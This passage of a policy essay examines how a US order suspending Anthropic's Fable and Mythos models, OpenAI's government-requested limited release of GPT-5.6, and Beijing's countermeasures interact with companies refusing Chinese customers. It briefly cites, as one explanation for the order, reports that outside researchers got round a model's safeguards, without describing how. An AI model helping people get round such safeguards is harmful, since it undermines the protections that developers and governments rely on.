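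The order that suspended Fable and Mythos came less than two weeks later. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, defended the restrictions in a South China Morning Post interview (Seth, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks US can keep AI lead*, 2026). He said the government did not want cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same concern that had led Anthropic to limit Mythos in April.

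The warnings may not have been the main cause. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three competing explanations: that outside researchers had got round the model's safeguards, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access without the White House's permission, and that the order continued the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Even if the quarrel was the real motive, Anthropic's account of Mythos made the order much easier to justify.

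The restrictions then reached Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July after officials reportedly approved, according to CNA's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026). Limited release is the part of Anthropic's policy that OpenAI most clearly adopted, and it did so because Washington asked.

This gives developers a reason to say less about the dangers of their models. McGuire suspected other companies were wondering whether they would get a similar letter once somebody found a flaw in one of their models. A company that publishes a frightening test result may lose sales, while one that has an equally dangerous model but publishes nothing may keep them, at least until the government's own tests reveal the danger.

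### Whom does Beijing answer?

Beijing might punish a company for refusing Chinese customers, or it might treat the refusal as part of American policy. The timing and targets of its response would help show which. A response to Anthropic's decision should have come soon after September 2025 and spared OpenAI and Google, while a response to Washington should follow American government action and apply to American companies or exports in general.

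Most of the evidence suggests that the Chinese government responds to the US government rather than to individual American companies. On 9 September 2026, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as common practice. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American companies had made similar accusations seven months earlier, but the ministry's threat depended on what the US government did next. China's draft export controls also came after the June order. They restrict technology leaving China and don't single out companies that refuse Chinese customers.

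The July 2026 warnings about Claude Code are the main exception, because they applied only to Anthropic. MacCarthy writes that Chinese authorities had implicitly tolerated the use of American models through intermediaries until they told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's. The official complaint concerned hidden code that Anthropic had written to enforce its restrictions, so Beijing was responding to the enforcement, and it did so ten months after the ownership rule. The warnings also came within weeks of the June order, and officials may have welcomed a chance to respond to Washington.

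Beijing can do little to punish a company that has already left China. The earlier Just Security essay notes that American AI laboratories have little direct business there to lose. It describes Chinese restrictions on critical minerals as a more serious threat, which would hurt American manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI models. If Anthropic persuaded Congress to ban sales to all Chinese-owned customers, any retaliation might therefore mostly hurt other companies.

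A better test would need a company to change its policy while US policy stayed the same. If OpenAI stopped serving Chinese-owned firms in Singapore, and Beijing then acted against OpenAI but not Google, that would be good evidence that Beijing responds to companies' own decisions.

### Does restraint reward the companies that keep selling?

One company's refusal to sell can give its competitors more reason to oppose a law against such sales. Microsoft already has a reason to resist one because ByteDance is a customer, and any business Microsoft gains from Anthropic's refusal adds to that reason. But Anthropic would have the same incentive if it still sold to ByteDance, so its refusal probably divides the industry's lobbying and makes a law somewhat easier to pass. Just Security notes that industry groups have already objected to the burden that the model theft bill would place on cloud companies.

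A company that leaves a market gives up some influence over the customers there. Microsoft got G42 to remove Chinese equipment by investing in it, and OpenAI can set conditions for the Chinese-owned firms it serves in Singapore. Anthropic can't set conditions for a firm that has switched to Qwen. It can still detect firms that evade its ban. It found alleged copying by Alibaba, which was barred, because the disguised accounts ran on computers that Anthropic could monitor.

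In the worst case, a customer moves from a careful seller to a careless one. If OpenAI's complaints about Microsoft's monitoring are fair, a Chinese developer that swapped Claude for Microsoft's service might find copying easier. The largest companies seem unlikely to gain this way. ByteDance was buying OpenAI's models from Microsoft while its engineers paid for Claude, so a fully enforced refusal would take away one of its sources without giving it a new one.
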